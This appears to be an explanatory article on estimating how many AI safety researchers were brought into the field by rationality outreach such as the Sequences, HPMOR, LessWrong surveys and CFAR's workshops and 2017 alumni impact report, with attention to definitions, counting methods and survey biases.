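# Measuring how many AI safety researchers came from rationality outreach

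## Rationality outreach and the claim that it produced AI safety researchers

Rationality outreach is public writing, fiction, online discussion and workshops meant to teach people to reason better. Most of it began with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who in 2000 co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and the community that formed around his essays from about 2006. Yudkowsky came to believe that AI far more capable than humans would, by default, be catastrophic for them. He hoped that some of those who learned to think clearly would share this worry and work on the problem. AI safety, the field that tries to prevent advanced AI from causing catastrophic harm, now includes people who read his essays or fan fiction when young, and admirers credit the outreach with bringing them into the field.

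Nobody has published a count of the AI safety researchers who would be doing something else today if rationality outreach had never existed. The available figures are counts of readers, workshop alumni or survey answers, and each means little without an exact description of what was counted.

### Essays, a novel, workshops and camps

In November 2006 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson began writing on a group blog, Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky's posts up to 2009 make up the Sequences, a long series of essays on how human judgement goes wrong and how to correct it, with a good deal about AI as well. They are collected in *Rationality*, whose online description presents them as an introduction to the ideas behind MIRI and behind substantial parts of effective altruism (EA), a movement for doing the most good with one's time and money. According to the EA Forum, EA's discussion site, Yudkowsky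 founded LessWrong, a web forum on rationality, in early March 2009 and used his old posts as its first content. A new team relaunched LessWrong in 2017.

*Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR) came next. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates its first chapter to 28 February 2010 and its last to 14 March 2015. It is a work of fan fiction with 661,619 words in 122 chapters, according to the New Statesman (2025). In the story, an Oxford professor has raised and homeschooled Harry, who approaches magic as a scientist would. It is free to read online.

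In-person teaching started with "minicamps" in 2011 and 2012, which grew into the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). According to the EA Forum's *Center for Applied Rationality*, Anna Salamon, Julia Galef, Valentine Smith and Andrew Critch founded CFAR in 2012. Its standard product was a residential workshop of about four days, usually for about thirty people. The Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC), a camp for mathematically gifted high-school students, first ran in August 2012. A European counterpart, ESPR, received a grant in 2017 from Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety work, and became a separate organisation in 2019.

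CFAR also ran events that were openly about AI. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* lists a three-week MIRI Summer Fellows programme in July 2015, which Open Philanthropy understood to have been fairly successful at recruiting MIRI staff, and a series of workshops with MIRI for computer scientists that began in February 2018. Rationality outreach therefore ranges from a free novel, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, to something close to a hiring programme, and a researcher who came through the novel is a different sort of evidence from one who came through such a programme.

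### Why teach reasoning to people one wants working on AI

Yudkowsky gave his reasons in a March 2009 essay, *Rationality*, now on the site Read the Sequences. He argued that many causes need supporters who are slightly more rational than usual, and that his own institute was an extreme case. After years of making no progress, he had "explicitly recursed on the job of creating rationalists", meaning that he stopped trying to recruit for the project and started trying to create the kind of people who could be recruited.

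Yudkowsky had found that people dismissed AI risk. A 2016 New York Times article, which Timelines Wiki quotes, reports that over the years he found people struggled to think clearly about the subject, and that Salamon, who had worked at MIRI since 2008, volunteered in 2011 to find a way around the problem. The case for AI risk runs through several abstract steps to a danger that nobody had seen, so people who rank causes by how vivid they are, or who wait for respectable people to worry first, will drop out before the end. The idea is that if such people learn to notice those habits, more of them should follow the argument through.

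Yudkowsky did not expect all of them to end up at MIRI. "Not all the rationalists I create will be interested in my own project," he wrote, "and that's fine." He asked people who taught rationality to keep quiet about their own cause while teaching, and to accept that other causes, such as atheism and marijuana legalisation, would get some of the benefit. Outreach that follows this advice is hard to measure, because it will often leave people more receptive to the AI argument without having mentioned it.

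Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI under its old name, the Singularity Institute, had a narrower target. In *Reaching young math/compsci talent* (2012), he wrote that the institute needed researchers who could invent new mathematics. He wanted to recruit young people because he thought they were more open to radical ideas, not yet tied to a career, and better at new mathematics, though several commenters disputed the last point. He considered HPMOR one of the best tools for reaching them because a surprisingly large share of people in mathematics and computing departments read it, but he gave no figure. He planned to send cheap printed copies of the opening chapters to leading departments and to support SPARC, a camp, at a cost of roughly $30,000. SPARC would have no classes on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival), but Muehlhauser expected it to draw talented students towards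 effective altruism in general.

Before SPARC opened, a commenter on that post asked whether it would do any better than established mathematics camps such as Ross and PROMYS, whose former students the institute could simply approach when they were older. A respondent said that those camps did not teach the same things or put students in touch with the institute, and asked how the commenter would measure effectiveness. The commenter was not sure what a good measure would be.

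From the start, CFAR had two aims, which its December 2017 impact report described as training people in rationality and having some of them become more likely to work effectively on the world's most important problems. Officially, CFAR did not single out AI at first, and LessWrong's *CFAR should explicitly focus on AI safety* calls this earlier mission "cause-neutral". In December 2016, Salamon announced in *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety* that CFAR would now concentrate on AI and machine learning students and researchers, on effective altruists choosing a career, and on "rationality geeks" ready to work on how thinking operates in confusing domains. CFAR would continue to run workshops for a wider public, partly because it needed the fees.

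Salamon explained the change by writing that AI safety was held back more by the quality of collective thinking than by the number of people who endorsed the cause or acted on it. By that standard, a head count would miss the success of a workshop that made one existing researcher much better, and would overrate a workshop that produced twenty enthusiasts who reasoned poorly. A count of researchers is still useful, but it measures something CFAR's leaders had said was not the bottleneck.

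The strongest claims concern Yudkowsky's novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. Scott Alexander recalls on his blog Astral Codex Ten that he and many others gently suggested that fan fiction was a poor use of Yudkowsky's time, since he was almost the only person working full-time on AI safety. Alexander now thinks they could hardly have been more wrong, and puts the readership in the hundreds of thousands. In a 2025 profile of Yudkowsky, which DT Next reprinted as *DoomsdAI*, Kevin Roose of the New York Times writes that employees of top AI companies routinely tell him, a little sheepishly, that the book inspired their choice of career. Funders have also acted on the idea. In April 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund (2019), which makes grants within effective altruism, recommended $28,000 for giving copies to winners of two mathematics olympiads.

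These accounts strongly suggest that the outreach had some effect, but they do not give a number of researchers or establish what should be counted. Roose's acquaintances say that a book inspired them, but they do not say that they would have chosen another career without it.

### Four things that "produced" can mean

Someone who says that the outreach produced a researcher may mean only that the researcher had some contact with it, by reading the essays or the novel, using the forum, or going to a workshop or camp. They may mean that the researcher first heard through the outreach that anybody worried about AI. They may mean that the researcher, when asked, names the outreach as a major reason for being in the field. Or they may mean that the researcher would not be in the field without it.

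Suppose a researcher named Ana read HPMOR at seventeen because a friend was reading it. She enjoyed it but took no notice of its author's other interests. At university she heard about AI risk in a lecture by a visiting philosopher. At twenty-four, halfway through a doctorate in number theory, she went to a CFAR workshop, spent most of an evening there discussing whether to change fields, and decided to switch to AI safety. She now studies the inner workings of AI models and says the workshop was a big part of the reason. But two friends from her department had already gone into AI safety and were pressing her to apply for a job. She thinks she would have switched within a year or so anyway.

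| Meaning of "produced" | Did the outreach produce Ana? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | Yes | She read HPMOR and attended a workshop |
| First hearing | No | She learned of AI risk from a lecture |
| Influence | Yes | She names the workshop as a major reason |
| Dependence | Probably not | Her friends were already drawing her in |

So a careful investigator could put Ana in the total or leave her out, with no disagreement about a single fact of her life.

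The four are not successively stricter, since a person can meet a later one without meeting an earlier one. Ana reports influence without first hearing. Without her two friends she might well have stayed in number theory, which would make her case one of dependence, although she first learned about AI risk from somebody else. Dependence does not require contact either. If the philosopher had picked up the subject on LessWrong, a student at the lecture could owe a career to a forum that he or she had never opened. CFAR acknowledged a version of this in 2017, when it noted that its methods could not capture effects on the wider community that reached people who had never attended.

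Anyone deciding whether to fund more outreach needs to know about dependence, meaning whether people would have become AI safety researchers without it. This is the only meaning of the claim that a list of names cannot settle, because a list doesn't show what those people would otherwise have done. Contact is easy to ask about but is the weakest evidence. A young mathematician who likes abstract argument is exactly the sort of person who reads HPMOR, and may also be likely to enter AI safety for other reasons.

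### Counting forwards and backwards

A forward count, such as CFAR's survey of its workshop alumni, measures how many people exposed to the outreach became researchers. A backward count starts with people in the field and traces what brought them there. MIRI did a small backward count among its donors. According to Timelines Wiki, it asked nearly everyone who had given it more than $3,000 in 2013 how they first came across the institute, and four had found it through HPMOR.

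With perfect information the two methods would find the same people:

*number exposed × share of the exposed who became researchers = number of researchers × share of researchers who were exposed*

Multiplying the number of readers by the share who became researchers gives the number of people in both groups, and so does multiplying the number of researchers by the share who had been readers. To use invented figures, if one in a thousand of 200,000 readers became a researcher, 200 people would be in both groups. They would make up 40% of a field of 500 researchers.

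The terms are hard to estimate. CFAR knows who came to its workshops, but nobody recorded who read a free novel on the internet, and "hundreds of thousands" could mean 200,000 or 800,000. The share who became researchers is even harder to estimate because it is so small. If it were one in a thousand, a random sample of a thousand readers would contain one researcher on average, and often none. Forward counts therefore work best for small channels that kept lists. Adding those counts together does not give a total, because some people appear in several. If separate counts found 50 researchers among forum users, 30 among workshop alumni and 20 among former campers, the total could be as high as 100, or as low as 50 if everyone from the workshops and camps also used the forum. The lists would also miss researchers who had only read the novel.

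Backward counts avoid the problem of the missing register, because the field is small enough to survey. But they give only a share, and converting it to a number of people requires knowing the size of the field. If 40% of respondents name the outreach, that means 200 researchers in a field of 500 and 800 in a field of 2,000, provided that respondents resemble non-respondents. Backward counts also miss people who entered the field and left, as well as readers who were indifferent to the outreach or were put off the subject by it, which matters for judging how well the outreach works.

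Neither method measures dependence by itself. The equation has no term for what the people it counts would have done otherwise. An investigator can ask them, as CFAR did in interviews with some of its alumni, but their answers are judgements about a hypothetical past rather than a count.

### Who is an AI safety researcher

The size of the field depends on who is counted, and the categories CFAR used for its alumni in 2017 show the difficulty. One was for people on a "technical AI safety career path", who had taken concrete steps towards such work but had neither a job in it nor a record of having done any. Another combined people who had worked at the AI companies DeepMind and OpenAI with people from GiveWell, which evaluates charities. These categories suited CFAR, which wanted to know whether its alumni were doing good, but they can't be converted into a number of researchers.

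Some AI safety research is technical, involving experiments on AI models or mathematics about how such systems might behave. Some is governance research, on the laws, treaties and company rules that might control AI. A count of technical researchers alone will be smaller, and the share credited to the outreach may differ, since MIRI's recruiters looked for mathematicians rather than lawyers. The total also depends on whether trainees count. If everyone on a three-month fellowship is included, the total rises whenever somebody funds another fellowship, whether or not the fellows stay in the field.

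AI companies employ safety teams, but they employ many more people to make the models more capable or to sell them. Roose describes the readers he meets only as employees of top AI companies, so some may work on capabilities or sales. From Yudkowsky's point of view, a reader whom HPMOR inspired to build more powerful AI is a loss. Safety and commercial work also overlap, since training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it safer in some respects and generally easier to sell.

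A workable definition of an AI safety researcher is a person whose main work is technical or governance research intended to reduce the risks of advanced AI, and who has a job or grant to do it. This includes safety staff at AI companies and independent researchers funded by grants. It excludes the companies' other employees, as well as the field's fundraisers, managers and event organisers. Trainees are counted separately. Under this definition, Ana became an AI safety researcher when she started her first paid post, not when she decided at the workshop to become one.

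## Counts of readers: the LessWrong community surveys

A forward count needs a list of the people exposed to the outreach. For readers, the closest thing to such a list is the survey of LessWrong readers that a volunteer has run in most years since 2009. Respondents say how they found the forum and what field they work or study in. Combining these answers would show how many readers arrived through Yudkowsky's novel HPMOR and later worked on AI, but the published results for 2012, 2022, 2023 and 2024 report them only separately.

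### Who fills in the survey

The blogger Scott Alexander started the survey, and other users later took it over. The index page for the series, *The LessWrong Community Census*, gives its first purpose as providing some data for people to argue over and practise on, and its second as learning about the users. Nobody designed the survey to follow careers. A user called Screwtape has organised it since 2022, and wrote in the *2023 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2023) that, to Screwtape's knowledge, no organiser had ever worked for LessWrong.

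The first survey drew 166 responses. Later surveys drew 1,090 in 2011, 1,195 in 2012, 1,636 in 2013, 1,503 in 2014 and 3,083 in 2016. Responses then fell to about 300 in 2017 and 61 in 2020. They partly recovered, with 186 in 2022, 558 in 2023 and 279 in 2024. Another survey opened in December 2025 and closed in January 2026.

These totals are a poor guide to how many people read LessWrong, because they depend heavily on how widely the survey was promoted. In 2016 people reposted the link on the blogs and social media sites that much of the community had moved to. In 2022 Screwtape deliberately advertised the survey only on LessWrong, and 172 of the 186 responses came in the first week. In 2023 about three-quarters of respondents found the link on LessWrong and another sixth on the chat service Discord. Mentions on two podcasts that December brought in roughly as many people as a banner on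 LessWrong's front page.

Respondents are not necessarily users of the site, either. In *2011 Survey Results*, Alexander could confirm that only 519 of that year's 1,090 respondents posted there, since the rest either had no karma (points users award each other) or skipped the question. The 2023 invitation also welcomed people who hardly read LessWrong but followed other rationalist blogs or were "really into HPMOR". That is a sensible way to survey a scattered community, but it makes the share of respondents who came through HPMOR harder to interpret, because the organiser specifically invited HPMOR fans.

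Many people who belong in the survey never take it. In 2012 another user counted 1,390 accounts with at least ten comments, but only about 600 respondents said they had ever commented. So some 800 active commenters had either left the site or skipped the survey. Alexander knew people whose lives more or less revolved around the community but who hadn't heard of the survey until he mentioned it. One spent more time on the chat channel than on the main site, and another mostly went to meetups.

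The gap is now wider. Alexander surveys his own blog's readers, and in the survey taken around the new year of 2025, 700 people said they identified as a "Less Wronger" or rationalist, and another 2,396 said "sorta". LessWrong's survey that winter had 279 respondents in total.

### How readers found the forum

HPMOR has been the largest source of referrals in every recent survey. In 2023, 149 people (28.5% of those who answered) said it had brought them to LessWrong. Alexander's blog came second with 85 (16.3%), followed by friends with 58, other blogs with 50 and search engines with 39. Only 21 people (4.0%) came from effective altruism sites.

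| Survey | Responses | Found LessWrong through HPMOR | Gave "Computers (AI)" as their field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 1,195 | 262 (22.1%) | 39 (3.3%) |
| 2022 | 186 | 51 (28.8%) | 32 (18.0%) |
| 2023 | 558 | 149 (28.5%) | 82 (15.6%) |
| 2024 | 279 | 57 (21.9%) | 41 (15.4%) |

(The 2012 percentages include people who left the question blank. The later ones do not.)

In 2011 the figure was 196 people, or 18%. The apparent growth between then and 2023 is mostly due to a drop in the number of respondents who had been around since Overcoming Bias, the group blog where the Sequences first appeared, and so could not have come through HPMOR. There were 265 of them in 2012 and 41 in 2023. Without them, HPMOR accounts for about 30% of the answers in 2012 and 31% in 2023.

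More surprisingly, the novel was still bringing people to the forum years after it ended in March 2015, though it accounted for a smaller share of newcomers than of earlier members. Screwtape wondered whether the 2023 result simply reflected readers who had joined while Yudkowsky was still writing, and so recalculated it for respondents who had been in the community for five years or less. HPMOR still came first, with 65 people, or 21.5%. By subtraction, it had brought in 84 of the roughly 221 others, or 38%.

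The same count in 2024, for people who had joined within the past year, gave 8 out of 42 (19%), one fewer than for Alexander's blog. These numbers are too small to show a trend. The group of 42 is also too large, since only 26 respondents reported being in the community for a year or less. It probably includes some who left that question blank.

The referral question allows one answer and asks only how respondents found LessWrong, so it is a very incomplete measure of who has read HPMOR. In 2012 Alexander also asked respondents whether they had read the novel, and 659 had read every chapter so far while another 190 had started. Together they made up 72% of the sample, but only 22% of the sample had come to LessWrong because of the novel. Most of HPMOR's readers on the forum had therefore arrived some other way, and may well have discovered the novel there.

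Many respondents have also read the Sequences. About a quarter had read all or nearly all of them in 2012, and around 40% had in the three surveys from 2022 to 2024. Some of that rise probably comes from a change in who answers the surveys. In 2024, 27% of respondents had written a post that made the front page, and Screwtape refused to believe that share was typical of the site's users.

### Readers whose field is AI

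The surveys' closest measure of a career outcome is a question about the respondent's profession. The options include "Computers (AI)", practical computing, other academic computing, mathematics, philosophy and law. As the table shows, 3.3% chose "Computers (AI)" in 2012 and 18.0% in 2022, and the share has stayed near 15% since.

Some readers of the Sequences surely went into AI, but the share could also have risen for other reasons. AI employed far more people in 2022 than in 2012, so the share would have risen in almost any group of programmers. The forum had changed too. One question in the 2023 survey was whether it had been good for the world that LessWrong had become "extremely heavy" in AI alignment content over the previous three years. (Alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with making AI systems pursue what people intend.) A forum full of alignment research attracts people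 who already work in the field. They then appear in the survey as readers who work on AI, although it was their work that led them to the forum.

Whatever caused the increase, the AI category is not a count of safety researchers. The question asks in what field people "currently work or study", so the category includes undergraduates. In 2023, 26% of all respondents were students. If students were equally common in every field, about 21 of the 82 people in AI would be students. The category also does not distinguish people who study how AI models might deceive their users from people who train models to sell more advertising. Many respondents probably do the second kind of work, since more of them had for-profit jobs than any other kind.

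It also leaves people out. Someone who researches AI treaties would probably choose law or "Other", and a mathematician working on the theory of AI agents might choose mathematics. The boundary with ordinary programming is also blurring. Screwtape remarked in the 2024 results that AI work had probably already become practical computer work, which is a separate option and the most popular one.

In the 2024 survey, 62 people said they belonged to the AI alignment community and 75 said they "sorta" did. Only 41 gave AI as their field, so at least 21 of the 62 did not. They may be researchers who listed another field, or programmers who are interested in alignment but don't work on it.

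The gap between reading LessWrong and worrying about AI was even wider in 2012. Alexander asked respondents which disaster was most likely to kill more than 90% of humanity before 2100. Even after years of Yudkowsky's essays, only 160 people (13.5%) chose his main worry, "unfriendly AI". More chose an engineered pandemic (272) or environmental collapse (171).

### Other questions that come close

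Four other items bear on whether the outreach produced researchers, though none of them counts any.

In 2012, Alexander asked how much people had given to CFAR or MIRI in the past year. The mean was $309 among 961 people, or roughly $297,000 in total, but at least three-quarters of them had given nothing, so a few large donors evidently supplied most of the money. The donations are a real effect of the outreach and may have paid researchers' salaries, but the donors can't be counted as researchers just for giving.

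In 2024 Screwtape asked respondents about workshops. Eighteen (6.7%) had attended a full CFAR-style workshop, and six more had taken at least one class. These numbers are too small for a meaningful breakdown by profession.

In the same survey, 34 people (about 13%) said they had found a job or an employee through the LessWrong community at least once, and 17 more thought it might have been a factor. This question comes closer to measuring dependence than any other in the series, because it covers the community's effect on people's careers and not just what they read. However, it includes every kind of job and counts employers together with the people they hired.

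The most promising item is a pair of questions that Screwtape included in 2024. The first asked for the most important problem in the respondent's field, and the second asked why they weren't working on it, with "I am" as the answer if they were. About 45% answered "I am", and many named AI alignment as the problem. The published summary does not match the answers to the two questions, but anyone could do so with the public data to count the people who say they work on alignment, and then see how many of them came through HPMOR. The count would be rough, since "working on it" could describe a salaried researcher or a student reading about the subject.

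The organisers' published results contain no table of referral source by profession. Alexander compared the referral answers of men and women in 2012, and Screwtape separated those of newer members from those of older ones in 2023 and 2024. Someone could build a table by profession from the public raw answers, but it would omit respondents who asked to stay out of the public file, who were about a third of the total in 2022.

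### What the 2023 figures can bound

Without that table, the overlap can only be given as a range. In 2023, 149 people had come through HPMOR and 82 were in AI, so anywhere from 0 to 82 people could have been in both groups. If coming through HPMOR were unrelated to being in AI, about 23 of the 82 (28.5%) would have come through it.

The figure of 23 is a calculated guess and could be too low or too high. HPMOR may appeal especially to teenagers who later study machine learning, which would make the true figure higher. But people who came to LessWrong for its AI research are disproportionately likely to be in AI and didn't need the novel to find the site, which would make the true figure lower.

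Estimating the number of AI safety researchers from the number of people in AI would require subtracting the students and those who build commercial systems, then adding the safety researchers who chose another field. Nobody has published figures for any of these groups, so the 82 is not an upper limit on the safety researchers who took the survey. The only firm upper limit on those who came through HPMOR is 184, which combines the 149 people who said they did with the 35 who skipped the question.

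The surveys are better at setting minimums. By 2012, at least 262 people had found LessWrong through HPMOR, based on their own answers. The 65 newer members who gave the same answer in 2023 had been in the community for five years or less, so they should not be among the 262, and the combined total is 327. That total might be up to 33 too high, because the newer group seems to include some people who did not say how long they had been in the community. HPMOR therefore brought at least roughly 300 people to the forum, and probably several times more, since many readers never answer the surveys. This is solid evidence that the novel recruited readers for LessWrong, but it does not show that any of them became AI safety researchers.

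The 2023 survey misses people who have left the community. Only 92 respondents had been in the community for more than ten years, and another 33 did not say. Even if all 125 had taken the 2012 survey, about nine in ten of the 1,195 people who took it did not take the 2023 one. The 2023 results would miss a student who read the Sequences in 2011, took a safety job in 2018 and stopped visiting the forum, although that student would be one of the outreach's clearest successes. They would also miss a student who read the Sequences in 2011 and left for an unrelated career. The share of early readers who became researchers could therefore be higher or lower than the share among those who remain, and we cannot tell which from the surveys.

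Even among those who did answer, the influence of LessWrong is hard to separate from that of effective altruism. In 2023, only 4% of them had come to LessWrong from effective altruism sites, but 28% considered themselves members of the movement and another 35% "sorta". If a respondent belongs to both communities and works on AI safety, the answer to "How did you find out about Less Wrong?" does not show which one mattered.

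### The missing question

The smallest useful change would be to split "Computers (AI)" in two and ask respondents whether their main paid work is research intended to reduce the risks of advanced AI. They could choose technical research, governance research, training for either, or none of these. Every respondent would need to see the question, because some safety researchers may have chosen law or mathematics as their field. Publishing the answers by referral source would then give a direct count of the safety researchers among respondents who came to LessWrong through HPMOR.

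The surveyors would need a second question about what respondents were planning to do before they came across any of this material, and roughly when they came across it. The answers would still rely on memory, but they would distinguish someone who was already applying for AI safety jobs when they found LessWrong from someone who was training to be an accountant.

In the *2025 Unofficial LW Community Census Request for Comments* (2025), the organiser set aside three questions for work and education, and offered to include a question from almost any branch of the community that wanted one. The organiser also proposed using the survey as a yearly evaluation of the whole rationalist project, by testing whether experienced members reason measurably better than newcomers, for example at putting accurate probabilities on their own guesses. This is a reasonable test of whether the outreach teaches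 people to think, but it does not show whether they work in AI safety.

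## Follow-up of workshop participants: CFAR's alumni survey and interviews

CFAR, unlike the LessWrong surveyors, knew who had attended its programmes. In 2016 and 2017 its staff wrote to every attendee, asked what they were doing, and tried to judge how much CFAR had influenced that. The resulting impact report of December 2017 is the most detailed forward count of any part of rationality outreach.

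In assessing its success, CFAR separated its effect on people from the additional effect those people had on the world because of CFAR, especially on AI risk. The impact report covers the effect on the world. According to Timelines Wiki, CFAR put the report online on the same day as its annual fundraising appeal, so the staff who did the counting had an interest in a large total. They were still fairly candid and pointed out several of the problems below themselves.

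### How CFAR decided who counted

In May 2016 CFAR asked its alumni whether they thought their positive impact on the world had increased because of CFAR. Those who said yes explained what they were doing differently and how CFAR had affected the change. A revised survey in June 2017 had more prompts for written answers.

Staff then read the answers and judged whether each person's current path was high-impact, whether it was substantially better than the old one, and whether CFAR had played a significant role in the change. They counted anyone who met all three criteria as having an "increase in expected impact" (IEI).

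Because the impact only had to be expected, a path could count as high-impact based on what the person might do later, as long as they were taking concrete steps. A student who had switched from physics to machine learning to work on AI safety could therefore have an IEI before doing any research.

CFAR had a fairly exact rule for counting donors. A donor had to have given at least $5,000 to effective charities or be planning to give 5% of their income. The gift also had to be $5,000 more than both what they used to give and what they would have been expected to give without CFAR. CFAR published no equivalent rule for careers, so the coders had to decide for themselves when a new job was "substantially" better and when CFAR's role in it was "significant". CFAR did not report how many people coded each answer or how often they agreed.

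Some of the coding rules lowered the total. About a quarter of respondents were coded as having no IEI because they had written too little for anyone to tell. Staff raised the total by adding a few alumni who had confirmed in conversation that they met the criteria.

CFAR had 894 alumni in June 2017 and found an IEI for 159 of them (17.8%). It put each of these alumni into one category, based on their main type of work.

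| Main type of work | Alumni | Who belongs to it |
|---|---|---|
| Donations | 32 | Donors to EA organisations or causes |
| Technical AI safety career path | 28 | People who had taken concrete steps but had no job in the field and no record of relevant work |
| EA career path | 27 | People doing or heading for EA-aligned work, other than technical AI safety and jobs at EA organisations |
| EA and AI organisations | 19 | People who had worked at, for example, DeepMind, OpenAI, Open Philanthropy, GiveWell or the careers charity 80,000 Hours |
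| Group leaders | 17 | People who led, or contributed significantly to, EA, rationality or AI meetups and events |
| MIRI | 15 | People who had worked at MIRI or collaborated with it |
| CFAR and its camps | 13 | People who had worked with CFAR, ESPR or SPARC, except those who worked at CFAR before attending a programme |
| Other | 8 | People contributing in other ways |

Donors are the largest group, and more than half of the 159 are in categories that don't necessarily involve AI research, so the 159 is not a count of AI safety researchers.

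### Three rates per alumnus

CFAR did not count researchers separately, so a rate has to be estimated from its categories. The strictest estimate uses only the MIRI category, which gives 15 out of 894, or 1.7%. Even that category is broad, because "collaborated with" could mean years of joint work or a single paper, and people who worked at MIRI need not have done research there. The estimate also leaves out everyone who was doing safety research elsewhere. There were such people, because CFAR's interviewees included staff from DeepMind's safety team and from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at the University of California, Berkeley.

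A middle estimate adds the 28 people on a technical AI safety career path to the 15 in the MIRI category, for a total of 43, or 4.8%. None of those 28 had a job in the field yet. Some presumably got one later, and others may have ended up in ordinary software jobs. So 4.8% would be the right rate only if all 28 became researchers and all 15 people in the MIRI category were researchers too.

The generous version also counts the 19 people from EA and AI organisations, for a total of 62, or 6.9%. It includes safety researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI, whom the other two versions miss, but also people who assess charities or give careers advice, and anyone who joined DeepMind or OpenAI to make AI more powerful. CFAR did not say how many of the 19 fell into each group.

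The true number could be even higher than 62, because somebody studying AI policy at a university would fit best under "EA career path", which excludes only technical safety work.

A more basic problem with all three rates is that an IEI is an improvement in a person's path, which need not involve entering AI safety. Someone who already worked with MIRI and became far more useful there after a workshop could meet all three criteria. This was probably not rare, since most of the AI safety people CFAR later interviewed had made AI risk a major focus before attending a workshop.

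The rates also leave out alumni who became safety researchers for reasons unrelated to CFAR. They therefore measure CFAR's influence, and the total share of alumni who work in AI safety must be higher.

The denominator is also a problem because the 894 alumni include the roughly half who did not answer the survey. Many alumni were also very new. CFAR gained 167 in 2016 and another 275 in 2017, some of them before the June survey (CFAR, 2017). Both facts suggest that the eventual rates would be higher than the calculated ones, but neither shows by how much.

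### Rating the size of each person's impact

In a count of IEIs, someone who donated $5,000 and the founder of a research institute count equally. CFAR tried to correct this by rating each person's increase on a scale of 0.1 to 10, borrowed from 80,000 Hours. On average, people at MIRI and at EA or AI organisations had the highest ratings, and donors and those in the "Other" category had the lowest.

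CFAR found that the ratings helped a little, but less than it had hoped. The scale ran from 0.1 to 10, a hundredfold range, and the staff thought that people's real impact varied by more than that. Without an upper limit, they could not say whether someone at the top deserved a 10, an 80 or a 200, and the choice would greatly affect the total.

As an invented example, suppose that 49 donors are rated 0.2 each and one founder is rated 10. The total is about 20, and the founder accounts for half of it. If the founder's rating should really be 200, the total is about 210, and the founder accounts for almost all of it. A coder could not tell from a short survey answer which rating is right.

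CFAR used the ratings to compare its ordinary workshops with its special programmes on AI, which were the MIRI Summer Fellows, a workshop on AI safety strategy, and a workshop for machine learning researchers. Rated impact per participant was about 3.3 times as high for the special programmes as for the ordinary workshops.

That figure is the average of two estimates. CFAR made two because many people had attended several programmes and it couldn't easily tell which had made the difference. For example, someone with a rating of 6 might have attended an ordinary workshop in 2014 and the MIRI Summer Fellows in 2015. One estimate credited the full rating to every programme a person attended, so the workshop and the fellowship would each get 6 points. This put the AI programmes ahead by a factor of 3.7. The other credited only the first programme, so the workshop would get all 6 points, and the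 AI programmes were ahead by a factor of 2.9.

Both methods are crude. The first counts the same points more than once, and the second gives no credit to a programme that changed the career of someone who had already been to CFAR. But they err in different ways and both give a factor of around three, so how CFAR divided the credit probably doesn't fully explain the gap.

It is much less clear that the programmes caused the gap. People who sign up for a three-week AI safety programme are more likely than most people to go into AI safety anyway. The ratings also came from staff who had decided the previous year to concentrate on AI risk, so they would naturally rate AI work highly.

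The figure of 3.3 is a ratio of rated impact, which includes donations and meetup groups, so it doesn't mean that the AI programmes produced 3.3 times as many researchers per participant. The ratio for researchers alone could well be higher, since the AI programmes were meant to produce researchers. The figure of 1.7% for alumni in the MIRI category is an average over two very different sorts of event, and the percentage for an ordinary workshop was probably lower.

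### The interviews

In July 2017 CFAR asked 29 of its highest-impact alumni for 20-minute interviews. It preferred people whose work related to existential risk and whom CFAR had plausibly influenced, and it excluded those whose impact came mainly from working at CFAR. Two of the 29 did not reply or did not want a profile. CFAR dropped five more whose paths it did not seem to have affected much, which left 22 people.

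Most of each interview was about what the person would have been doing without CFAR. The interviewers asked about "counterfactual you", meaning the same person in a world where he or she had never come across CFAR. They chose this question so that politeness would not inflate CFAR's apparent effect. People asked whether a workshop changed their life may say yes to be polite, but if they agree that their counterfactual self would be doing something valuable, CFAR's effect looks smaller. The interviewers also asked about other influences, partly so that people would not overstate CFAR's role.

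CFAR wrote up each interview as a profile of about two pages and sent it to the interviewee to check. Staff then read the profiles and estimated how likely each person was to be doing roughly the same thing without CFAR, and what share of the credit CFAR deserved, from 0% to 100%. They also estimated how replaceable the person was, and how large a donation the employer would consider equally valuable.

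CFAR chose 12 of the 22 people profiled for their impact on AI safety, nine for technical work and three for other work. It chose the other ten for their impact on the EA community, for example through jobs at 80,000 Hours or on the new LessWrong. CFAR estimated that 13 of the 22 had an increase in expected impact worth at least as much as a new hire at an EA organisation.

The interviews are better evidence of influence than the survey codes because CFAR asked each person what they would have done otherwise. They also give smaller numbers. The nine technical people are 1.0% of the 894 alumni, and all 12 AI safety people are 1.3%. CFAR interviewed only a few of its alumni, so these rates underestimate the share it influenced.

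But not all of the 12 people in AI safety were established researchers. CFAR included 12 of the 22 people mainly for work it expected them to do in future. This is a different group of 12, though the two may overlap. Only four people in this second group already had substantial impact from past or current work, and two had a new job or accomplishment since the interview. So at most eight of the 22 were included mainly for future work and did not yet have substantial impact. If all eight were in AI safety, only four of the 12 people in AI safety had substantial impact already.

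Perhaps the most useful result of the exercise is that CFAR dropped five people. Staff had thought it plausible that CFAR had influenced all 29, but a short conversation changed their minds about five of the 27 they could assess, or nearly one in five. If the survey codes were wrong equally often, the generous count would fall from 62 people to about 50. The real error rate could easily be lower, because the survey respondents had at least written that CFAR changed something. It could also be higher, because 20 minutes with a member of CFAR's staff is not a very rigorous test.

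CFAR's question about replaceability matters because a head count also depends on whether somebody else would have filled the job. A commenter on *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* argues that such a programme's real impact depends on whether the trainee would have got the job without it and whether the employer could have found someone just as good. If MIRI would otherwise have hired an equally able mathematician, CFAR changed who did the research without adding a researcher. CFAR did not publish the answers to its replaceability question.

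CFAR published none of the profiles. They contained personal details, and CFAR compared its judgements about them to those hiring committees make in private. It acknowledged in its report that this makes the analysis hard for outsiders to check. It also acknowledged that by choosing only successful alumni, it would tend to miss anyone it had drawn away from more valuable work. A net count would have to subtract those people, and nobody has tried to find them.

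### How much influence was enough

When the report came out, one reader asked whether CFAR counted somebody as "affected" if they merely said there had been some counterfactual effect, or whether it applied a stricter test. The report lists the questions that staff asked themselves but gives no cut-off, so a coder who thought CFAR deserved 10% of the credit for a career might or might not have called that significant.

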